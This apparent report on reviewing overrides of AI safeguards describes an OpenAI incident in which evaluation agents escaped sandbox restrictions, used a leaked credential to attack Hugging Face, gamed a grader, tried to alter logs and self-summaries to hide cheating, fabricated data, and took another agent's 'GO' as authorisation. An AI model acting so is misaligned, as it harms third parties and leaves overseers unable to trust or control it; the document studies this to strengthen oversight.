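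By 27 June, one team had seen the message board and the on-call responders had seen suspicious activity from the evaluation itself. Yet the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July still lacked the essential information. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which team made the observation in May, whom it told, or whether it could have asked for a stop. A reviewer with access would start with these questions, because an unanswered alarm is a different problem from a team noticing something odd and moving on.

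OpenAI also concedes more in its companion post than in its technical report. In the report, it writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In the post, published the same day, it writes that they "should have", an admission that people failed to act when they had reason to. The company adds that it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

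### Finding missed overrides

The advice of 27 June may have been a missed override. Reviewers can judge separately whether the evidence warranted a stop, but only if they find the decision. It will not appear in any log of overrides, so they would have to look for it in one of several other places.

For each alert that staff closed without action, reviewers need to know what staff saw, who closed it and what reason they gave. An organisation that examines only the alerts before a disaster will get a distorted picture, because it misses the similar alerts that led to nothing. It should also examine a random sample from ordinary periods. If staff close 200 alerts in a quarter and reviewers conclude that two in a random sample of 40 warranted a stop, the best estimate is ten missed overrides that quarter, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be from two to about 30.

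**Near misses** are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. On 8 May, an agent tried to get internet access through Artifactory and failed. By 26 May, others had succeeded. The failed attempt was the less harmful one to learn from. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to share information about both incidents and near misses with the government, which developers can do only if they record them.

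**Decisions to continue.** Reviewers can mark each point where the system kept running after somebody knew of a problem, and ask who chose to continue. The restart on 7 July was an explicit decision. In late May there may have been no decision, because the team that saw the agents' activity may have assumed that someone else was responsible for dealing with it.

Reviewers can also compare these cases with occasions when the organisation did stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways its earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access. If staff paused one system and left another running on similar evidence, reviewers should find out what differed. It may have been the evidence, the people on duty, or that colleagues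 were using one model every day while the other was working unattended in a sandbox. Comparing decisions from before and after the July break-in needs more care. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one agent got past its internet restrictions, but by then the break-in had changed what staff regarded as serious.

OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Responders traced the alert of 27 June to something the agents were doing, so it was real, and under this rule that finding would have been a reason to pause. The rule might not have applied, however, because OpenAI links it to the monitoring of model reasoning and the June alert came from a network security tool. Such a default also helps reviewers, because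 a responder who leaves the system running has to conclude that the alert is a false positive, and a reviewer can check that conclusion later.

### OpenAI's guidelines for misalignment investigations

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that make investigating misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, part of the case that training is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. The other two parts of the guidelines cover technical safeguards and operational practice. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and expects to revise them.

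The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agent transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that no one alters them by accident and investigators can rely on them. OpenAI also proposes live monitoring that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run before it causes harm.

These measures would help most in establishing what the AI system did. An automatic pause would also have meant that nobody had to decide in the first minutes whether the activity of 27 June was serious enough to stop. But the newspaper's account mentions no requirement to record why staff let a run continue, or to trace who had seen earlier signs. Unaltered transcripts of every agent would not have explained the advice given on 27 June. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude deployment, so they are better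 suited to the training runs where the message board first appeared than to the July evaluation.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, also from September, covers some of what is missing by setting out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag a case for investigation, and that a published report will include what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered it. The flagging rule would have given the team that saw the message board in May an obvious next step. An account of how a problem was discovered partly addresses whether there were earlier signs, but it usually begins with the sign people finally acted on and can leave out the ones they passed over.

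The US agencies' practices have a similar emphasis. They define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's rules or controls. (The agencies call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions.) Operators should preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation needs them. Because the definition of a control incident depends on what the agents do, it does not cover a case where staff ignore a clear warning and the agents happen to do nothing serious. An organisation that investigates only control incidents will not examine the decision to ignore that warning.

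### A model's own account as evidence

Much of what OpenAI has published about motives comes from text the agents wrote while working. How much reviewers can trust this text depends on what they want to establish.

An agent's reasoning is most useful when it contains something that a misleading account would leave out. During the attack, one agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still to find the solution. A reviewer can infer that the agent considered whether it was authorized, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader, while describing the attempt openly in their reasoning. In those cases, the reasoning was more accurate than the output. None of the attempts OpenAI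 observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

Reasoning text can also correctly explain why an agent acted and still contain false statements about the world. Many agents already had the right answer to their task but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would check how they had obtained it. Another agent at first held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a second agent posted "GO" on the message board, the first wrote that authorisation had arrived. A reviewer who believed this would record an approval that no person gave.

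One agent's account does not represent the others. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. OpenAI chose the passages it quotes, which show that certain kinds of reasoning occurred but not how common they were. A review needs counts across all the agents. It should also state how investigators searched, because OpenAI tuned its monitors after the event to find behaviour it already knew about.

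An absence of suspicious reasoning is even weaker evidence. OpenAI now evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Reviewers should obtain that result for the model under review so they know how much they can infer from finding no suspicious reasoning.

A model's later account of its own actions deserves the least trust. ITPro reports two cases in which OpenAI's models altered the summaries of their own work, in one of them to cover up mistakes or misaligned behaviour. The model that searched for earnings figures in May found none, so it invented some and presented them as data from the requested source. The problem has persisted in newer models. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release in September partly because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, according to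 a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Reviewers can use an agent's explanation after an override to decide where to look, but they shouldn't record it as a finding.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence, and relying on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent can't reach. That is a good rule for establishing what an agent did, but it is too strict for establishing why, because logs rarely reveal a reason and the agent's reasoning text may be the only direct trace of one. Reviewers can instead test a stated reason against behaviour. For example, if agents wrote that they turned to the message board because their tasks seemed impossible, the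 board should be full of tasks that no model had solved, as it was at OpenAI.

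## Judging whether the override was justified

An emergency override was justified if it was the best choice available, given what people could know at the time. Reviewers can't judge this from the result alone, because nobody observes what would have happened without the override. In the patching case, the agent patched 40 servers and the threat had ended by 03:40. The patches may have shut the intruder out, or the intruder may have left for another reason.

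How much reviewers can learn about whether an override was justified depends on the kind of override. A stopped system does nothing more, so reviewers never learn whether it would have caused harm. When a person overrules a warning, later events may show whether the warning was correct. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* gives the example of a plant operator who ignores an AI system's advice to replace a pump, keeping a spare ready, to see whether the old one fails. Few emergencies are safe enough for such a test, and even the plant operator learns little from one warning, because a pump with a 30 per cent chance of failing will usually keep running. After a safeguard suspension, reviewers can see what the agent did, but they have to estimate how much harm the emergency would have done if everyone had waited.

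### Four combinations of decision and outcome

Luck can make a sound decision end badly or an unsound one end well, and each combination of decision and result calls for a different response.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | Keep the practice and write down the reasoning so that others can use it | Support the person, repair the harm and look for ways to lower the risk next time |
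| **Unsound decision** | Treat it as a near miss and correct it as firmly as if harm had followed | Repair the harm and find out why the decision seemed reasonable |

Organisations are most likely to mishandle cases in which a sound override ends badly or an unsound one ends well. Colleagues may copy an unsound override that ends well. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* describes this problem among surgeons, who may come to treat a lucky result as a reliable pattern. It recommends asking, after a good result, whether the team was right for the right reasons.

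If a justified override ends badly, the organisation may change a rule that was working. Suppose an engineer halts a delivery-scheduling AI system because a credible alert suggests it is sending drivers' personal data to strangers. The alert turns out to be false, and a thousand parcels arrive late. The alerting system needs repair, but a new rule requiring a director's permission for every stop would make the next real leak worse by delaying the response.

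### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Two biases make it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how likely it looked beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew when making it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group was not told the result. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so three of them received false information. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed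 it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one sample, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57 per cent.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. A reviewer's task is similar when trying to work out what an engineer could have foreseen.

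Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to students. One sentence about the Gurka war said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were told the British won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among students who were told no outcome. Reviewers can make the same error when they look for earlier signs. Anyone who knows about the break-in at Hugging Face will find the alert of 27 June clearer than OpenAI's on-call staff did.

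FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is moderately large. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an overall effect of only 0.12. The bias may be weak when people read stories about strangers and have no stake in them.

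Studies of professionals who judge other professionals' work are closer to an override review. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, to rate the care in 21 cases in which the anaesthetic had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

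Every case in that study had a bad outcome of some kind, so it can't show how people rate care when they don't know the outcome. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. Each doctor rated four cases, each randomly assigned a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome. The table gives the percentage of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

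| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44 | 84 | 88 |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9 | 31 | 43 |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5 | 8 | 24 |

In the abdominal case, the bad outcome made good care look inadequate. In the chest-pain case, three times as many doctors accepted poor care when they knew the patient had recovered. The outcome made no significant difference in the fourth case, a headache for which the care was excellent. Reviewing only failures would therefore address only half of the problem, because a success can also make a careless override look acceptable.

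People can't remove outcome bias by disapproving of it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known experiment with 692 participants and found the bias even among those who said that outcomes should not count. Concentrating on the process doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors marked trainee doctors who made the same diagnostic oversight in every version of a case. The pass mark was six out of ten. The average mark was 6.26 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if the patient came to harm, even though about 97 per cent of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's process. These results weaken the case for relying solely on the process-focused questions that Credentialing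 Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends for reviews of doctors. The questions are useful, but reviewers should answer them before they learn the outcome.

Some dispute that these shifts are errors. *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias* (Gerken, 2024) examines Hedden's argument that the evidence for hindsight bias is largely misguided. An outcome is evidence about risk, and Fischhoff himself accepted that learning how one event ended can justify changing an estimate for similar events.

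Suppose an engineer thinks a suspension carries either a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of serious damage, and considers the two figures equally likely. The engineer's best estimate is the average, 11 per cent. If the damage then occurs, the higher figure becomes ten times as probable as the lower one, and the best estimate for a similar suspension rises to about 18 per cent. The organisation should use 18 per cent in future planning, but reviewers should judge the engineer's decision on the 11 per cent estimate, because it would be unfair to hold the engineer to a figure that depends on the outcome.

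### Judging a file that ends at the decision

Instructions and good intentions do little to stop reviewers from being swayed by the outcome, so the safest course is to withhold it from them. Someone who won't judge the case can prepare a file that ends at the moment of decision. In the patching case, the file would end at 02:10 and contain the alerts about the intruder, the state of the monitor, the engineer's declared reason and the limits the approver set. It would leave out the 40 patched servers, the 12 unrelated changes and the late restoration.

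Reviewers could then proceed as follows:

1. Each reviewer reads the file alone and writes down how likely harm seemed, both with the override and without it.
2. Each reviewer records whether the override was justified, unjustified or impossible to judge, and why.
3. The reviewers compare their answers and then open the rest of the record.
4. Anyone who changes their verdict must point to a fact that people could have known at the time and that the file lacked.

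In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested related methods in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Estimating the risk before learning the outcome reduced the bias somewhat, and imagining other outcomes also helped a little. The most effective method was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand. For an AI agent, that probability might be how often it took harmful actions in tests without a monitor. If the organisation has such a figure, it belongs in the file.

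The person who prepares the file usually knows what happened and may pick out the signs that now look important. A fixed rule, such as including every alert from the previous 24 hours, limits this. Reviewers may also guess the outcome if they only see disasters, so the organisation should mix in overrides that ended well. A small company, where everyone will already have heard what happened, could exchange files with another team or firm, or at least have someone who was asleep at the time write down an estimate before the morning meeting.

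Reviewers need a separate file for each decision in an event. In the patching case, the engineer also stopped watching the agent at 03:40 without ending the suspension, and reviewers should judge that choice on what the engineer knew then. For a possible missed override, the file should end when staff chose to carry on.

### Clinicians' overrides of medication alerts

Reviewers also need a standard, and medicine has the most experience applying one. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. The doctor can override the warning. These overrides are routine rather than emergency decisions, but there are enough of them that researchers can check samples against written criteria.

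*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The two rates don't rise and fall together. In one study of dose warnings, doctors overrode 93 per cent, and reviewers judged 89 per cent of those overrides appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys, doctors overrode only 78 per cent, but reviewers found just 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean either that the warnings are poor or that people are ignoring good ones, and reviewers can tell which only by examining cases.

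Sampling also matters. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged the override appropriate for 68 per cent of 496 drug-interaction alerts. All of these alerts came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the figure may not hold for other clinicians. Still, it suggests that a person who often overrides a system may usually be right to do so.

Reviewers in the 23 studies agreed closely, with kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) also found more agreement than chance would explain when 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 mishaps. But reviewers who all know that a patient died may agree because they share a bias. Agreement is more reassuring if the reviewers judged the case separately and without knowing the outcome.

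A definition can also miss some overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* counts a case as an override if the doctor accepts the warning but orders the same drug for the same patient within 48 hours. An engineer who accepts an AI reviewer's refusal and then sends the same code through another route has likewise overridden the reviewer.

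The medical method only partly applies to AI systems. A pharmacist can look up a safe dose, but an engineer has no comparable table for deciding when an intrusion justifies suspending a monitor. An organisation can write some criteria in advance, such as a list of safeguards that nobody may suspend alone. For everything else, reviewers have to compare the risks directly.

### Comparing expected losses

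An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. By this test, an override is justified if the expected loss it seemed likely to prevent was greater than the expected loss it seemed likely to add. In symbols, the condition is

a × L > b × M + C

where *L* is the loss the emergency threatens and *a* is how far the override lowers its probability. *M* is the loss the override might cause, *b* is the added probability of that loss, and *C* is any certain cost, such as lost service during a stop.

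Suppose that in the patching case the intrusion threatened a loss of 500,000 pounds, and patching at once lowered the probability of that loss by 0.3. The expected benefit was then 150,000 pounds. Suppose also that an unmonitored agent had a 0.02 chance of causing 1,000,000 pounds of damage in 90 minutes, an expected loss of 20,000 pounds. If there were no other costs, the override was clearly worth making.

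The monitor then stayed off for another 320 minutes, which brought no benefit because the threat was over. At the same hourly risk, this added an expected loss of about 71,000 pounds (20,000 × 320 ÷ 90). The true risk was probably higher because the engineer had stopped watching. Suspending the monitor was the right decision, but it should have been turned back on when the threat ended.

If reviewers treated the night as a single decision, they would see that the whole suspension had an expected benefit of 150,000 and an expected loss of about 91,000, for an expected net benefit of about 59,000. They would miss that more than three-quarters of the expected loss was avoidable.

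The verdict on the first 90 minutes depends on guesses, so reviewers should see how much those guesses can change without changing the verdict. The table varies the probabilities and keeps the two possible losses fixed.

| Reduction in the chance of the intrusion loss | Chance of damage by the agent | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 150,000 | 20,000 | Justified |
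| 0.10 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 20,000 | Justified |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Even |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 25,000 | 50,000 | Unjustified |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 150,000 | 200,000 | Unjustified |

If only one guess is wrong, the error has to be large to change the verdict. The benefit from patching would have to be below 0.04, or the risk from the agent above 0.15. If both are wrong in the unfavourable direction, much smaller errors are enough. A reviewer who thinks patching would have lowered the risk by 0.10 and a colleague who says 0.05 might easily reach opposite verdicts, and neither could prove the other mistaken. In such a case, the right finding is that the decision was within the range of reasonable judgement. The verdict on the later 320 minutes is much firmer, because with no benefit, any risk makes the suspension wrong.

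An override that was better than doing nothing still isn't justified if the engineer had a better option. For example, the engineer might have been able to limit the agent to the 40 exposed servers in five minutes, which would have kept nearly all the benefit and removed much of the risk. Reviewers should count only options that the engineer knew about or should have known about, and allow for the time needed to find them.

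Reviewers shouldn't expect someone fighting an intruder to do this arithmetic. They need to ask whether a competent engineer with the same information could have believed the override was worth the risk. The arithmetic is also easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined disaster will justify any override. Reviewers can make this harder by writing down their own figures before they hear the engineer's. They should also include losses to customers and other outsiders, which someone trying to restore a service may overlook.

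### Blame-free review and just culture

A finding that an override was unjustified leaves open how to treat the person who made it. Advocates of blame-free review argue that the finding should have no disciplinary consequences. Reviewers depend on people to tell them what they saw and why they acted, and few will do so candidly if they could lose their jobs over their answers. Punishment also does little about the conditions that led to the mistake. Fischhoff similarly argues that some failures are inevitable where information is limited, and that condemning the people involved without improving the system is unfair and self-defeating.

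Critics object that a promise of no blame protects misuse as well as mistakes. An engineer could suspend an approval step to leave work early, claim there was an emergency and rely on the promise. Colleagues who follow the rules and anyone the agent harmed would notice.

The usual reply is "just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. It protects honest mistakes and keeps discipline for conduct that nobody could defend. Organisations that use it commonly separate three kinds of conduct:

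- **Error.** The person did something they did not intend. An engineer means to suspend the monitor on one group of servers and types the name of another. The organisation supports the engineer and makes the names harder to confuse.
- **Risk-taking.** The person chose to depart from a rule but underestimated the danger or thought it acceptable. An engineer leaves the monitor off until morning because everyone on the team does. The organisation talks to the engineer about the risk and removes whatever makes the shortcut attractive.
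- **Recklessness.** The person knew that the risk was serious and unjustified and took it anyway. An engineer suspends a monitor that has just blocked the agent from deleting customer records, only to finish a task on time. Discipline is appropriate.

Declaring an emergency that the person knows to be false is deliberate misuse, and none of these protections applies to it.

Reviewers can't classify the late restoration in the patching case from the record alone. If the engineer forgot, it was an error, and an automatic cut-off would prevent another. If the engineer remembered but left the job to the day shift, it was risk-taking. Reviewers have to ask the engineer, who is more likely to answer truthfully if they know that neither answer leads to punishment.

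Outcome bias affects these categories too. In one of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, 169 people in the United States read about a farmer who housed her workers near a river. She expected no flood that year and spent the money for flood protection on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a flood killed a worker and his two children. Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and judged the farmer more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment, although she had made the same decision on the same information. A disaster could likewise lead reviewers to classify an engineer's risk-taking as "recklessness." Reviewers should therefore classify the conduct from the file that ends at the decision.

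### Piper Alpha and reluctance to stop

Discipline usually falls on people who acted, but failing to act can do far more harm. On 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline network and kept producing after the fire began. The pressure they maintained helped to drive oil back towards the burning platform. Their managers were reluctant to order an expensive shutdown without approval from onshore. Earlier shutdowns would have reduced the fuel reaching the fire, but they would not have prevented the first explosion, and it is uncertain how many lives they would have saved.

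Hindsight bias applies here too. The managers knew that Piper Alpha was on fire but had poor information about how badly, and knowing the death toll makes their choice harder to understand than it was that night. But under the expected-loss test, stopping was justified if the chance of preventing a very large loss outweighed the cost of stopping, even if the managers couldn't have foreseen the disaster.

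The same choice can arise with an AI system. Suppose that halting a test of AI agents costs 50,000 pounds in lost work, and that letting it continue could lead to a break-in costing 5,000,000 pounds. If halting the test would reliably prevent the break-in, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 per cent. Reviewers of the advice of 27 June at OpenAI would need to ask whether the evidence put the risk above the equivalent threshold, rather than whether a break-in seemed likely.

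With a threshold this low, most justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. If staff stop the test whenever the risk is 2 per cent, every stop will be justified, but in 49 cases out of 50 there would have been no break-in anyway. The cost of each stop will be on record with the name of the person who ordered it, while nobody will be able to identify a break-in that it prevented. Managers who judge by results would criticise nearly all of these people, and their colleagues would learn to wait for stronger evidence. An organisation that wants its staff to stop a dangerous system in time has to tell them in advance roughly how small a risk is enough, and then support those who act on it even when nothing was wrong.

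## Who conducts the review and who must be told

The engineer who suspended the monitor in the patching case knows more than anyone else about what happened that night, but also has the most to lose from the verdict. Someone further from the event has less at stake but usually knows less about it, so an organisation choosing a reviewer has to decide how much knowledge to give up for independence.

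### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Overrides that warrant it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team involved | Everything it saw and did | Highest on its own system | Lowest | Hours or days | All, as a first step |
| A separate internal function | Records from every team, if management allows it | Good, and broader than one team's | Moderate | Days or weeks | Those that exceeded their limits, or that the team's own manager made |
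| A board committee | Anything it demands from executives | Often low on technical matters | High towards executives, low towards the company | Weeks | Those by senior executives, or with a risk of serious harm |
| Invited outsiders | What their agreement grants | High, but new to the company's systems | Depends on the terms | Weeks or months | Those that harmed outsiders, or where staff dispute the facts |
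| A public authority | What the law lets it compel | Varies | Highest | Months or years | Those with grave public harm or suspected concealment |

A team should review each of its overrides within days. In the patching case, only the engineer can explain how closely they read the agent's commands. But the team is badly placed to judge whether its own incident lead should have refused permission.

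A separate internal group, such as a safety or audit group, can compare cases from different teams. At OpenAI, such a group could have connected the message board that one team saw in May with the alert that on-call staff handled in June. Because the group's members still work for the company, they are more independent if they report to the board of directors than if they report to the executive whose projects they examine.

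Directors can demand documents that an audit group might not get. Few directors can read an agent's logs, so they depend on the staff they oversee to select and explain the evidence. Outside reviewers can supply that expertise, but they first have to learn how the company's systems work. A public authority can conduct a review without the company's consent, but it may lack people who can reconstruct what an AI agent did.

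### What research on debriefs shows

The best evidence for letting a team review itself comes from research on debriefs, a broader term that includes after-action reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, which they equate to an improvement of about 25 per cent. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, drew on 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79. If performance follows a bell curve, this puts the average person who had a review ahead of about 79 per cent of those who had none. These comparisons support the method much more firmly than Garvin's cases from Haiti do.

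Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found signs that debriefs work better with a facilitator and a set structure, but they present this only as a potential effect. An organisation could reasonably ask someone from another team to run the meeting. That person would keep the discussion in order and make sure junior staff speak, which is a different job from deciding whether the override was justified.

Neither result shows that a team judges itself fairly. The studies measure how well people perform after the review, and a team can improve at its work while being wrong about its past decisions. For example, a team might conclude after every intrusion that it had no choice but to suspend the monitor, even though a safer option was always available. If it patched servers faster each time, a study would still record an improvement. People in a training exercise also have little reason to protect themselves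 from blame, whereas an engineer whose override may have exposed customers' data has a strong one. The research therefore supports making the team responsible for learning from an override, but not giving it the final verdict when the stakes are high.

### A rule for escalation

An organisation should decide before an emergency who will review each kind of override, because afterwards the people involved will have preferences about who the reviewer is. The rule proposed here chooses the reviewer based on the severity of the override and the position of the person who decided on it. If the two criteria lead to different reviewers, the more independent one conducts the review.

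| Severity | Who decided | Reviewer | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects were limited and reversible, and controls returned on time | A member of the team | The team | The internal function, which checks a sample |
| The override exceeded its scope or expiry, or put customers' data at risk | The team's manager | The internal function | The executive responsible for safety, and any affected customers |
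| It could have caused serious harm outside the company | A senior executive | A board committee, with outsiders it selects | The full board, affected organisations and any authority the law names |
| It caused grave public harm, or someone concealed evidence | The board itself | A public authority, or outsiders without ties to the directors if no authority has the power | The authority and the people harmed |

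Severity should depend on what could plausibly have happened, so that a dangerous override doesn't go to the most lenient reviewer just because the result was lucky. In the patching case, an engineer made the decision and nothing broke, but the overrun of more than five hours is enough for the case to go to the internal function.

The second test concerns the person who decided on the override, who may not be the person who carried it out. Suppose a senior executive phones the on-call engineer and orders them to remove an AI model's output filter because it is blocking a demonstration for an important customer. The log shows the engineer's name, but the executive made the decision, so under the rule the case goes to the board committee, even if the filter is restored within ten minutes and the model does nothing harmful.

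When an executive orders an override, the record should go to the board committee automatically, so that no engineer has to report a superior. The committee should choose any outside experts itself. The executive can give evidence like anyone else, but should not be able to edit the findings or decide which staff the reviewers meet. A company too small to have a board committee could agree with another firm to review each other's executive overrides.

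The same tests apply to missed overrides, but they are applied to the person who chose to carry on instead of the person who acted. When a junior employee orders a precautionary stop, the team's own review is normally enough, since a heavier process would discourage such stops.

### METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

Three invited outsiders investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives their findings and describes how they worked, with enough detail about their terms for other organisations to learn from the arrangement.

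OpenAI and the investigators first planned two days on site at the end of July. After the team asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. During the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end, it had about 1,300. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the agents' work on fooling the test's automatic scorer.

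METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The team needed the models because three people could not read all the transcripts in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so AI agents did most of the reading.

#### Who set the scope

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first date because that was when a model gained administrator rights on Artifactory, and the last because that was the day of the final significant attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the training runs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

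The agreement also listed seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. All seven concerned the models, their instructions and their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The questions therefore did not cover the on-call staff's advice of 27 June, even though it fell within the agreement's dates. An organisation that wants outsiders to review an override can copy much of this arrangement, but it would have to add questions about what staff knew and decided.

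Even so, the outside report filled a gap in the company's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the researchers told the agents to use one specified weakness in the target software and said that any other approach would count as a failure.

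#### Redactions

The parties agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The agreement also let the investigators state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they couldn't describe. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property, while the private version had more than 100.

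These terms were better than some that METR had accepted before. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested an open model for misuse, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post for approval. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. That test overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, so METR and Redwood were working at OpenAI under stronger and weaker terms at the same time. Because terms can vary this much, readers of any outside review need to know which ones applied.

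#### Objections and replies

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the investigators' short time on site and heavy reliance on AI agents. The investigators concede much of the criticism about AI agents. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They reply that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That is probably true, but another company's model could have checked a sample of the conclusions.

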